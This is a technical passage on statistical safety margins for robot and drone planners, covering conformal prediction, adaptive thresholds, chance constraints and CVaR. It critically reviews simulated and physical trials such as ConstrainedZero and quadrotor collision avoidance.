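A designer can detect this fault from a fairly short record by counting how often the robot overshot by more than the planner's margin, which should be exceeded in only 10% of stops. In 100 stops, a calibrated planner has about 10 such overshoots, and this one has about 26. A calibrated planner would have 20 or more in only about one in 500 tests of this length. Rare faults, such as mistaking one doorway for another, are harder to find because they may never occur in 100 stops.

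Calibration also does not remove false confidence, since a satellite operator's probabilities can match the collision frequencies while the operator misses every collision.

### Margins from past errors

The designer could double the planner's standard deviation, but the margin would still depend on the error being Gaussian. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the past errors themselves, whatever the shape of their distribution. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the *split* version, which works as follows:

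1. Fit a predictor to one set of data.
2. Use it to predict n other cases, and record the error in each. (Its errors on the data it was fitted to would be too small.)
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, and sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest error as the safety margin, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For the robot, the error is how far it travels past its intended stopping place. Suppose the designer has recorded 99 stops and wants an error rate of 5%. Then (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest overshoot. The next overshoot is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, which has a 5% chance.

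With a true error of 0.5 m, this margin would be about 0.82 m. Under a 5% limit, the overconfident planner would keep a margin of 0.41 m and fall 21% of the time. A planner that allowed for every distribution with the right mean and variance would keep 2.18 m. Conformal prediction avoids most of that extra distance because it uses the record to estimate how common large errors are.

The argument requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally probable. The predictor doesn't have to be good, but a bad one produces large margins. The error can be any score of how badly a prediction fits, including the scores that some robots use to decide when to ask for help.

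### How much data a rare failure requires

The rule works only if ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is no larger than n. Otherwise it asks for an error beyond the largest on record, and the margin is infinite. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, state the requirement as

n ≥ (1 − ε) ÷ ε

An error rate of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 comparable past cases. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest recorded error, so a single unusual stop determines it.

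Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the records the designer might have collected. With 99 stops and a target error rate of 1%, the margin is the largest of the 99 overshoots. If they all happen to be small, the margin is too small. The chance that the robot's true error rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. To be 95% confident that the margin from the one record actually collected is large enough, the designer needs 299 stops. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes the same number of trials in a row without a failure.

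| Error rate | Fewest cases for a finite margin | Cases for 95% confidence in that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 299,572 |

The last row shows the limit that the passengers in the aircraft example accepted. An airline could perhaps collect data from 100,000 flights, but the flights would have to be comparable, and a new engine or autopilot might mean starting again.

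*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces the need for data by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of rare large values, to the recorded errors and extrapolating to errors larger than any on record. This method again assumes a shape for the distribution. The assumption is reasonable if large errors are more extreme versions of ordinary ones, but not if they have a different cause. For example, data from 1,000 stops with working brakes can't be used to predict what happens when the brakes fail.

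### Average risk and the risk at hand

The error rate can be 5% over all stops but much higher under some conditions. Suppose 90% of the robot's stops are on dry floors, with an error of 0.4 m, and 10% are on wet floors, with an error of 1.2 m. A margin of 0.77 m gives an overall error rate of 5%, but the rate is 2.7% on dry floors and 26% on wet ones. Someone who owns 1,000 robots may care mainly about the overall rate, but a person standing next to a robot on a wet floor needs to know the 26% rate.

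The designer can calibrate separately for wet floors, which takes at least 19 wet stops for a 5% error rate. Each further distinction, such as the robot's load or speed, divides the data again. Alternatively, the designer can divide each error by the error size the planner predicted, so that the margin grows where the planner is less certain. This scaling helps only if the planner can detect that the floor is wet.

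### Planning with an inaccurate model

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses this kind of margin for robots whose motion nobody can model accurately. The method requires an approximate model, calibration runs on the real robot, and practice problems drawn independently from the same distribution as future problems. It doesn't require a known limit on the model's error.

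For each practice problem, a planner finds several plans that succeed according to the approximate model. The robot carries them out, and the designer records the problem's error, which is the largest distance between the robot's predicted and actual states at any moment in any of these plans. With 100 practice problems and a required success rate of 90%, the margin is the 91st smallest error. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by this margin, and plans as if the approximate model were exact.

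Because each error covers a whole run, the designer doesn't have to add up risks step by step. A planner searches for good plans, so it may favour those for which the model is too optimistic. Taking the largest error over all the plans solves this problem, because the margin then covers every plan that the model approves, whichever one the planner picks. But there are far too many plans to try them all. Natraj and colleagues tried ten per problem, so their proof does not strictly cover their experiments.

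They prove that a plan with these margins works on the real robot with at least the required probability, but they stress that this is an average over problems, not a guarantee for each task. The failure rate among the problems that the planner solves may also exceed the limit. If the planner found plans for only half the problems, all the large model errors might fall in that half, and the failure rate there could be double the limit.

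The experiments simulated a steered vehicle that moved 5–20% more slowly than its model predicted, and a quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. Each map had five randomly placed round obstacles, and each setting had 100 test problems. The only baseline was the same planner without margins. For the quadrotor, about 80% of plans succeeded when the required success rate was 30%, and 100% succeeded when it was 90%, compared with about 55% for the baseline. The vehicle's success rate also exceeded the requirement at every setting, and the advantage of using margins grew as the model got worse.

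These rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan with margins, and it found fewer as the requirement rose. The margin is cautious because many departures from the predicted path are harmless, and plans made to a 30% requirement succeeded 80% of the time. Even 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. With 100 practice problems, the method cannot be used for limits much below 1%.

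### When the planner changes its own data

Suppose a designer records a robot's errors while it drives slowly and gets a small margin from them. The small margin lets the planner take faster routes, and the errors grow at higher speed, so the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. The same happens if people react to the robot, because a pedestrian who walks steadily past a slow robot may jump back from a fast one.

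Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the plan in stages. They start with a margin known to be safe, collect errors under the current plan, and calculate a new conformal margin q. Before changing the plan, they add an allowance for how much the change could affect other people's behaviour. If q is smaller than the current margin r, the next margin is

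(q + κr) ÷ (1 + κ)

where κ is a bound on how far other agents' paths can shift for each metre by which the margin changes. In a simulation with six quadcopters, r started at 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore 3.82 m, and after four more updates it was about 1.02 m.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the margin was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path 90% of the time, and with the allowance it did. Without the allowance, the margin contained almost none of the paths in the early stages, even though the planner recalibrated each time. A planner that calibrated only once ended up with a margin about 30% smaller, which also contained almost none of the paths. In the quadcopter simulation, the allowance made no difference to safety, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and none occurred with any method.

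The method depends on knowing κ, and the guarantee fails if people react more strongly than this bound allows. The proof that the margins settle also requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopter test, although the margins did settle in that test. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance for controllers that respond to the robot's state as it moves.

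No such bound is necessary if the agent's choices change only how often it takes each action, and not what the actions lead to. The agent knows how likely its old and new policies are to choose each action, so it can reweight the old data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, one whose risk is known to be acceptable, and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, no action may be more than β times as likely as under the safe policy.

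Suppose the safe policy chooses a bold action 1% of the time and the new policy would choose it 50% of the time. With β = 5, the bold action gets a weight of 5% and the cautious one keeps its 50%, so after rescaling the agent is bold 9% of the time. The method raises β from a low value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. The estimate allows for the next case turning out as badly as possible, which matters in this example because 1,000 past choices contain only about ten bold ones.

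In a test that imitated protein design, more than 80% of the proposed sequences became unusable without the limit. With the limit, the method kept this share near the chosen level. Some limits above 60% improved the designs slightly because the agent wasted fewer trials. But a wasted trial does little harm, and these results provide little evidence about limits of 1% or less.

The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues limits the average risk across possible data sets. An average of 5% could mean that half of the data sets lead to a policy with no risk and half to one with a 10% risk. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead limit the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds the allowed level. They calculate an upper bound on risk that covers every candidate policy at once, so it still applies to whichever policy is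 chosen afterwards. But the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, and it is weakest at the start, when the agent has the least data.

### Adjusting the margin after each error

All these methods need some knowledge of how the data will change. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, needs none. It replaces the fixed error rate ε with a working rate εₜ, which it updates after every prediction:

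εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the margin. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss. With a larger γ, the margin adapts faster to change but fluctuates more.

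Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions the share of misses differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) ÷ (Tγ)

With the same values and a starting rate of 10%, this limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and one point after 18,100. The proof relies on the fact that if the working rate falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so the next prediction cannot miss and the rate rises again. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit on excess misses: in a run of any length, the number of misses exceeds 10% of the predictions by at most 21. These results require no assumptions about the data.

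A test on share prices used the rule to predict each day's volatility with a target error rate of 10%. The fraction of correct predictions in each two-year window was compared with what random draws at a 10% error rate would produce. This is a useful calibration test because a good long-run average can hide a bad year. The adaptive rule stayed within the random variation for all 12 shares, while a fixed error rate clearly failed for some, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

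But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, the first three predictions could all miss without violating the guarantee. The rule widens the margin only after a miss, which is too late if the miss sends the robot over the edge. An infinite margin also doesn't help a moving car, which has no plan that satisfies it.

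The rule is much more useful when misses are common and harmless. A robot that predicts pedestrians' positions every second will make many errors while everyone is far away, and can correct its margin before anyone comes close. Moss and colleagues instead use the rule to adjust the limit on the probability of failure during planning.

### Errors in a hidden state

When the robot can't observe its state directly, the designer also has to calibrate its state estimates. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a conformal bound on the estimation error over a whole run. If the bound holds with probability 1 − α and the controller keeps the estimate at least that distance from unsafe states, the true state stays safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. This calibration needs recorded runs with measurements of the true state.

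Vahs and colleagues avoid that requirement by applying the conformal rule to the belief's own particles. Their controller ranks the particles by how close each has come to the unsafe region, and keeps enough of them safe to meet the limit. The method is valid if the particles are independent draws from the true belief. It corrects for the limited number of particles, but not for a wrong model. If the sensor is twice as noisy as the model assumes, the particles are too close together, so the margin is too small.

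In two simulated tasks with 100 runs each, this controller reached the goal safely in 99% and 95% of runs. The best tree-search planner did so in 56% and 0%, although those planners limited expected cost, not the probability of failure. In a third task, the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. It did not move when the probability of failure between measurements was limited to 1%, so Vahs and colleagues raised the limit to 10%. Over a ten-second run with 50 measurements, that limit guarantees only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of staying safe. The robot stayed safe in 87–97% of runs, depending on the settings, so the guarantee explains very little of its success.

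Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, calibrate the sensor model inside the belief update. They estimate how often a camera gives each reading in each true state. These rates stay the same when a new policy takes the robot to some states more often, although the camera's overall error rate changes. Because the data are limited, they estimate an interval for each rate instead of a single value. The update then produces a set of beliefs, and a guardrail blocks any action that is too risky under even one of them.

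Suppose a taxiing aircraft has a 20% chance of being too far left before its camera reports that it is in the centre. In 100 test images taken too far left, the camera wrongly reported "centre" five times, so the 95% confidence interval for this error rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. If the camera correctly reports "centre" 95% of the time, the chance that the aircraft is too far left falls to 1.3% using the 5% estimate, or 2.9% using the top of the interval. With a 2% limit, a planner with a single belief would continue, but the guardrail would stop it because 2.9% exceeds the limit.

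Scarbro and Mangal prove a lower bound on safety over a fixed number of steps if the true rates lie within the intervals. The full method is too slow for their largest models, and a faster version that samples beliefs lacks this guarantee. The intervals cover only the conditions in the test images. If fog raised the camera's error rate to 40%, the chance that the aircraft is too far left would be 9.5%, but the guardrail would still calculate at most 2.9%.

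## Planning experiments in simulation

In a simulator, a designer can run a planner hundreds of times and compare its failure rate with the limit it had to meet. This test is of little use for a planner that calculates risk exactly from the simulator's own model. One planner that calculates risk from a model is RAO\*, which Santana and colleagues demonstrated on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents. Once its search is complete, the execution risk of its policy follows from the model, so runs in that model can only confirm that the risk was calculated correctly. Simulated runs are better evidence about planners that estimate risk from samples or with a neural network.

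Zhitnikov and Indelman used samples to compare their constraint on beliefs with an ordinary chance constraint. A simulated robot had to pass a round obstacle on its way to a goal, using beacons to locate itself. It planned one step ahead, 21 times per run, for 50 runs with each constraint. With a required safety of 0.9, the robot collided in 2 runs under the constraint on beliefs and in 19 under the chance constraint. With a required safety of 0.7, it collided in 7 runs under the constraint on beliefs and in 39 under the chance constraint.

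Even so, the chance-constrained robot stayed within its limit, because a 10% risk at each of 21 steps allows up to 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89%, of runs to end in a collision. When the robot planned two steps ahead, the difference almost disappeared, with 5 collisions against 7 at a required safety of 0.9, and 7 against 5 at 0.8. A two-step chance constraint applies again after the first observation, which removes much of the averaging that Zhitnikov and Indelman object to.

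### A network that predicts failure

ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, sets a limit on the probability of failure over the whole run, so its failure rate can be compared directly with that limit. It extends BetaZero, a planner that adapted the game-playing program AlphaZero to problems with hidden states. Like AlphaZero, ConstrainedZero combines a neural network with a tree search.

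The network receives a summary of the belief, mainly its mean and spread. It outputs the reward the agent can expect, a preference for each action, and the probability that the agent will fail at some point from now on. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the planner runs many simulated episodes and records, for each step, the belief, the preferences found by the search, the reward that followed, and whether the agent later failed. In the second, the network trains on these records.

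For the failure output p, the training loss is −log p if the run later failed and −log(1 − p) if it did not. If a fraction q of the runs from similar beliefs fail, the average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. Training therefore moves the output towards the observed failure rate. That rate depends on what the agent does later, so a belief from which a good policy would fail 1% of the time gets an estimate of 50% if the current policy fails half the time.

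The summary can also hide a danger, because different beliefs can have the same mean and spread. If the robot is certainly on either the fourth or the seventh floor, the network can assign the same risk as if the robot were probably somewhere in between.

### A search with a moving threshold

Before each action, the planner builds a tree of possible future beliefs by repeating these steps:

1. Choose an action that promises a high reward or that the search has rarely tried, from those whose estimated risk is within the current threshold.
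2. Sample a hidden state and an observation, and update the belief.
3. Continue until the search reaches a new belief, and use the network to estimate the reward and risk from there.
4. Pass both estimates back up the tree. The risk of an action is the average over all the simulated futures that began with it.
5. Adjust the threshold.

Step 4 combines present and later risk with the formula p + (1 − p)p′, which Moss and colleagues derive by assuming independence. The assumption is harmless in two of their three tasks, because a run in those tasks can fail only at its end.

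The threshold starts at the requested limit Δ. Whenever an action's estimated risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ), where η is a small step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the actions it has tried at that belief. When it selects an action, it uses the larger of this threshold and Δ, so the limit is never stricter than requested and at least one action always passes.

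Moss and colleagues adapted the rule from adaptive conformal inference, but reversed its effect on caution. When that method sets margins, it widens them after each error, whereas ConstrainedZero accepts more risk after each estimate above the threshold. ConstrainedZero also responds to the planner's own estimates rather than observed failures, so the proven limit on the long-run share of errors does not limit how often the agent fails.

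In the main experiments, the step size η was 0.00001. With a 1% limit, raising the threshold to 2% in steps of this size would take about 1,000 estimates above the threshold. But if the least risky action has an estimated risk of 40%, the threshold jumps to 40% at once, because at least one action has to pass. With such a small η, most of the effect comes from that requirement.

### Results on three tasks

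In the localisation task, called LightDark, an agent moves up or down a line and has to stop within one unit of the origin. It fails if it stops anywhere else. Its position readings are most accurate near a light ten units from the origin, so it may need to move away from the goal to find out where it is.

The second task imitates ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The agent can change its climb rate to avoid another aircraft. It loses one point for its first alert and one for each reversal. In the third task, the agent manages the underground storage of carbon dioxide. It can drill, take measurements, change the injection rate or stop the project, and any leak counts as a failure.

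The table gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average return, which is the total reward with later rewards discounted.

| Planner | Localisation, limit 1% | Aircraft, limit 1% | Carbon storage, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Same planner with a fixed limit | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
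| Network's preferred action, no search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |
| Predicted reward only | 72%, 28.00 | 16%, −0.20 | 38%, 4.27 |
| Predicted risk only | 80%, 0.05 | 0%, −1.62 | 0%, 0.00 |

ConstrainedZero met the requested failure rate in each task, as far as 100 runs can show. Its advantage over taking the network's preferred action without searching is clear only in the aircraft task, where the difference in return is more than three times its standard error. Search apparently helped mostly by improving the network during training.

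In the aircraft task, the search without a network scored exactly zero, so it never issued an alert. Its 32% failure rate is therefore an estimate of how often these encounters end in a near collision if nobody acts. The version with a fixed limit scored exactly −1, so it issued an alert in every encounter. Its three failures are weak evidence that it exceeded the limit, because a planner with a true failure rate of 1% would have at least three in 100 runs about 8% of the time.

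Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero on the localisation task with BetaZero, which has no limit on risk and subtracts a penalty for each failure. They tried penalties from 10 to 1,000, compared with a reward of 100 for a correct stop. ConstrainedZero did better than the trade-off curve these penalties produced, and its results varied less.

Such a penalty is hard to choose in advance. With a penalty of 1,000, stopping is better than never stopping whenever the chance of being wrong is below 9%, but the actual failure rate depends on how long the agent finds it worthwhile to keep looking. ConstrainedZero needs less tuning, but still some. Larger values of η gave higher returns and riskier behaviour, and Moss and colleagues chose their value of η after trying several on the localisation task.

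### Why the fixed limit failed

On the localisation task, the version with a fixed 1% limit failed 66 times in 100, yet its average return was twice that of ConstrainedZero because it stopped early. Its 34 successful runs scored an average of 81 out of a possible 100, while ConstrainedZero's averaged about 13 because it took much longer to find its position. The fixed limit made the agent only slightly more careful than the planner with no limit, which used only predicted rewards. That planner scored the full 100 in each successful run, which means it stopped immediately, and it was right 28% of the time.

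Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit doesn't respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions. Their formulas suggest a more specific cause. The search multiplies an action's score by 1 if its estimated risk is within the limit and by 0 otherwise. If every action exceeds the limit, every score is 0, and the search has no basis for choosing an action.

This could easily happen at the start of training, when the network's estimates are usually far above 1%. The agent would then act more or less arbitrarily and often fail. The network would correctly learn from those runs that the agent often fails, so its estimates would stay above 1% and no action would pass. The moving threshold breaks this cycle by letting the least risky action through. As the agent's behaviour improves, the estimated risks fall.

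Under this explanation, a fixed limit can fail even when the learned estimates are correct. The estimates describe the risk under the agent's current behaviour, but whether an action is acceptable depends on how well the agent could behave afterwards. Averaging over simulated futures makes this worse, because a safe first move gets a high risk estimate if the search also tries risky moves after it.

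The estimates were not reliable either. An agent that looked one step ahead and always took the action with the lowest predicted risk failed in 80% of the localisation runs. In the carbon storage task, the same rule never caused a leak, but its return was zero.

The experiment cannot show which part of the threshold rule solved the problem, because the fixed version lacked both the gradual adjustment and the requirement that one action pass. A third version could have kept the limit at 1% and chosen the least risky action whenever none met it. If that version had done as well, the conformal part of the rule would be unnecessary.

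### What a rising threshold gives up

A planner with a fixed limit can report that no acceptable plan exists, whereas ConstrainedZero always finds an action to take. If its least risky action has an estimated risk of 40%, it takes that action even if the designer asked for at most 1%. This is reasonable for an aircraft already on a collision course, but much less so for an agent that could stop and ask for help, unless stopping is one of the actions the planner considers.

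The threshold can also stay too high. Suppose it jumps to 40%, and further search then lowers the estimated risk of one action to 0.5%. Each estimate within the threshold lowers the threshold by only one ten-millionth, so another action with a 30% risk may still pass. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can move the planner away from the requested level of safety, but argue that a fixed limit does not guarantee safety either.

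Later work has tried other ways to limit risk during a search. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) removes dangerous actions from the tree as soon as the search identifies them, along with their effects on the averages higher up. Suppose that after some first move, the search has tried two actions ten times each, one worth 100 and the other 20. The first move's average is 60, but if the action worth 100 turns out to be unsafe, removing it lowers the average to 20.

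The search tree contains only safe actions whenever the search stops. In simulation, the chosen action was much safer than the baseline's, even after very few search steps. The safety guarantee applies only to the tree built so far and doesn't cover observations the search hasn't yet sampled.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets the threshold from observed failures instead. The system uses a learned model to predict the risk of a spill during a short sequence of robot actions. The designer collects sequences that caused spills and records the highest risk the model predicted during each one. With 99 recorded spills and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth lowest of these predictions. If the model often predicts low risks for real spills, the threshold falls and the system intervenes more often. ConstrainedZero's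 threshold, by contrast, rises when the estimated risks are high.

If past and future cases are exchangeable, the system accepts at most 5% of the sequences that would cause a spill. This error rate is like the share of collisions that a satellite operator misses. The 5% limit does not restrict how many safe sequences the system blocks.

### Placing an object in an uncertain slot

In a simulation by Enwerem and colleagues, a robot arm has to place a box in a slot with 8.75 mm to spare on each side. The initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm in each direction. If the arm simply aimed at that estimate, the sideways error would be within the clearance about 53% of the time.

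Enwerem and colleagues tested their controller at three settings, which varied the share of the worst cases it considered. A fourth controller used only the mean of the belief.

| Controller | Success | Trials with outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, worst 50% of cases (roughly risk-neutral) | 55% | 27% |
| Belief, worst 10% of cases | 73% | 0% |
| Belief, worst 5% of cases | 82% | 0% |
| Point estimate | 50% | 0% |

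Comparing the first and last rows most nearly isolates the effect of the belief. Neither controller concentrates on rare bad outcomes, but only the first uses the whole belief. The first controller succeeded slightly more often than the last, but also made contact more often. The much larger rise in success, from 55% to 82%, came from concentrating on the worst cases while keeping the same kind of belief. These figures suggest that a belief helps when the controller concentrates on the worst cases, and that averaging over the belief achieves little.

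This comparison does not show that CVaR is better than a chance constraint. The point-estimate controller is called chance-constrained, but it checks a safety margin at only one value of the unknown. It does not place a limit Δ on a probability computed from the belief. A fairer comparison would use a controller that applies such a limit to the same 16 samples that the CVaR controller uses.

With only 16 samples, the two constraints can coincide. At the strictest setting, CVaR depends only on the worst sample, so the constraint requires every sample to be safe. A chance constraint with a 5% limit would require the same, since one failure in 16 is 6.25%. The methods would still differ when no candidate movement met the requirement, because the CVaR controller's penalty grows with the size of the violation. The controller also applies CVaR to the cost of the movement, and Enwerem and colleagues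 changed both settings together. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of either use of CVaR.

Each setting had only 11 trials, so 82% means nine successes and 55% means six. If two controllers were equally good and had 15 successes between them, chance alone would put one ahead by at least three about 36% of the time. The 50% figure for the point estimate cannot come from 11 trials, so either that controller had a different number of trials or the figure is a mistake. The evidence on contact is somewhat stronger. The two cautious settings had no contact in 22 trials, while the risk-neutral one made contact in three of 11. If contact were equally likely in all 33 trials, all three cases would fall in the risk-neutral group only 3% of the time.

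Both cautious settings violated the safety margin, even though the simulator recorded no contact. The paper reports a minimum margin of −23.4 mm for both and defines a negative margin as a violation. The controller's clearance model represents surfaces by a limited number of points, which may explain the discrepancy.

### What 100 runs can show

If a planner's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with no failures at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. For 11 runs, the exact value is 24%.

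| Failures in 100 runs | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10.2% |

ConstrainedZero's single failure on the localisation task is consistent with the 1% limit but does not show that the planner meets it. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a 19% chance of failing at most once in 100 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 473 runs with only one failure.

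For the aircraft task, Moss and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), uses the observed failure rate as p, so it gives zero whenever no failures occur, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

A hundred runs are more than enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 66%, but too few to choose between planners with true rates of 1% and 2%. More runs would often be practical, since simulations are easier to do than flights or robot trials. But rerunning a trained planner measures only how its results vary between runs, and training it again might produce a planner with a different failure rate.

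### When the planner and the simulator share a model

The other main weakness of these experiments, which more runs would not fix, is that they cannot reveal a mistake in the model. ConstrainedZero uses the same model to generate the training episodes, simulate possible futures in the search, update the belief and run the tests, so any mistake is also present in the simulated world. A close match between requested and achieved risk is still evidence that the network and the search work well together.

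The overconfident robot in the previous section falls 12 times as often as its 1% limit allows, because its real position errors are twice as large as its planner's estimate. If a simulator used the same estimate, the robot would meet its limit in simulation, and more runs would not reveal the problem.

Zhitnikov and Indelman similarly criticize ConstrainedZero because its network is trained in advance on simulated data, so the size of its errors on real data is unknown. They add that it is unclear how large a network must be to represent the risk accurately, and that a very large one might be too slow to use during planning. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge similar limitations in their own study, which included no hardware tests and no deliberate difference between the planning model and the simulated world.

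A simulator can include a deliberate difference between the planner's model and the vehicle. Natraj and colleagues made a simulated vehicle slower than its planner's model predicted, which tested how well the margins worked under a known kind of error. A designer can repeat the test with worse sensors, slippery floors or delayed commands, but has to think of each fault before simulating it.

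## Trials on physical robots and aircraft

Trials on real machines can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. But they are slow, and researchers often control the conditions so closely that the robot's belief is correct by design.

### Two drones and two people

In *Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance for MAVs in Dynamic Environments*, Zhu and Alonso-Mora (2019) had two small quadrotors (drones with four rotors) swap places in a laboratory. The researchers added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 6 cm in each direction, to the true positions from a motion capture system and gave the planner only the noisy readings. A filter combined these into a Gaussian belief, whose mean was on average 5 cm from the true position.

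The drones used *model predictive control*, a form of continual replanning. Each plan covered the next second of flight in steps of 0.05 s. At each step, the probability of hitting the other drone had to be at most 3%.

Two drones collide if their centres come within 0.6 m of each other. The planner replaces this spherical boundary with a flat one facing the other drone, so it can use the same margin rule as for the robot at the drop. If the errors are equal in every direction, an average error of 5 cm means a standard deviation of about 3.1 cm for each drone and 4.4 cm for the gap between them. Limiting the collision probability to 3% then adds about 8 cm to the 0.6 m. An older method enlarges each drone by three standard deviations, which adds about 19 cm in total.

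Each planner made 50 swaps at each of three noise levels. A planner that used only the point estimates failed in 18 of 50 swaps at the noise level above, and in 32 of 50 when the noise doubled. The chance-constrained planner and the older method never failed, but the chance-constrained planner's flights were shorter and faster.

These results are a weak test of the 3% limit itself. The limit applies to each step separately, so the union bound on the risk of a whole flight reaches 100% after 1.7 seconds. But the drones completed 150 swaps without a failure, which puts the true failure rate per swap below 2.0%, with 95% confidence. Zhu and Alonso-Mora argue that a limit for the whole flight would be too conservative when the drone replans so quickly. Their planner also penalizes coming close to anything, so the constraint was not the only thing keeping the drones apart.

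In another trial, the drones followed set paths while two people walked among them. The planner modeled each person as walking at constant velocity with random Gaussian acceleration added. The drones stayed at least 0.6 m apart and outside the ellipsoids the planner had drawn around the people. The planner found no acceptable plan in 2.8% of its attempts, for up to 0.45 s at a time, and the drones slowed down until it found one. The trial had no baseline, and one flight is too few to test a 3% limit.

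### Fifteen flights through an obstacle course

In *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026) flew a palm-sized Crazyflie drone between obstacles for 7.5 seconds at a time. Motion capture tracked its position, so the main uncertainty was how far it would stray from its planned path. They limited the probability of failure to 10% at each moment.

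The margin was set by conformal prediction from 20 simulated flights. Each flight's score adds up the disturbances and any failures of the controller to correct them, multiplying each contribution by 0.14 for every step since it occurred. After two steps, a disturbance counts for 2% of its original size, so the margin stays about the same along the whole path. It would have grown with every step if the disturbances had been added at full size.

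The drone stayed within the margin throughout all 15 flights, and D'Silva and Tsukamoto conclude that it met the chance constraint. But a drone with a 10% chance of failure per flight has about a 21% chance of completing 15 flights without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence takes 29 flights without a failure.

The flights also tested a weaker version of the method, which assumed that the errors were Gaussian. Collecting enough flights for every new course would be impractical, so D'Silva and Tsukamoto fitted a Gaussian to errors from earlier flights and drew the 20 sets of disturbances from it. They compared the method with a Gaussian planner only in simulations of a car, with 200 runs per setting. At the worst moment of the harder test, the Gaussian planner broke the constraints in 20.5% of runs and the new method in 1.5%.

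### A walking robot in rooms full of chairs

With motion capture, a robot doesn't have to work out from a camera what is in the room, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested this part on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to cross an 8 m by 8 m room containing four to eight chairs without hitting any of them. A neural network drew boxes around the objects in the robot's depth images, and some of these boxes missed part of a chair.

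The method sets a margin for the boxes from a few hundred example rooms. For each room, it finds the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every chair from every sampled viewpoint. It then applies the conformal rule to the enlargements from all the rooms. For a requested 85% probability of safety, the margin was 0.73 m on each side of a box.

With that margin, eight chairs 0.6 m wide could block more than half the room. The robot avoids this by combining its views, treating a place as occupied only if that place lies inside the enlarged boxes in every view so far. If the boxes from every viewpoint contain the whole chair, their overlap does too, and this overlap shrinks as the robot moves.

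A single bad view can erase part of a chair from this map, so the margin has to hold from every viewpoint, including those the robot reaches only because of a new plan. The baseline also used conformal prediction but averaged the errors over viewpoints, which gave a margin of only 2 cm.

The robot made one attempt with each method in each of 30 room layouts. With the larger margin, it was safe in 27 of them. The baseline wrongly classified some occupied space as free in every layout, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. If the methods were equally safe, a difference this large in favor of the larger margin would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments.

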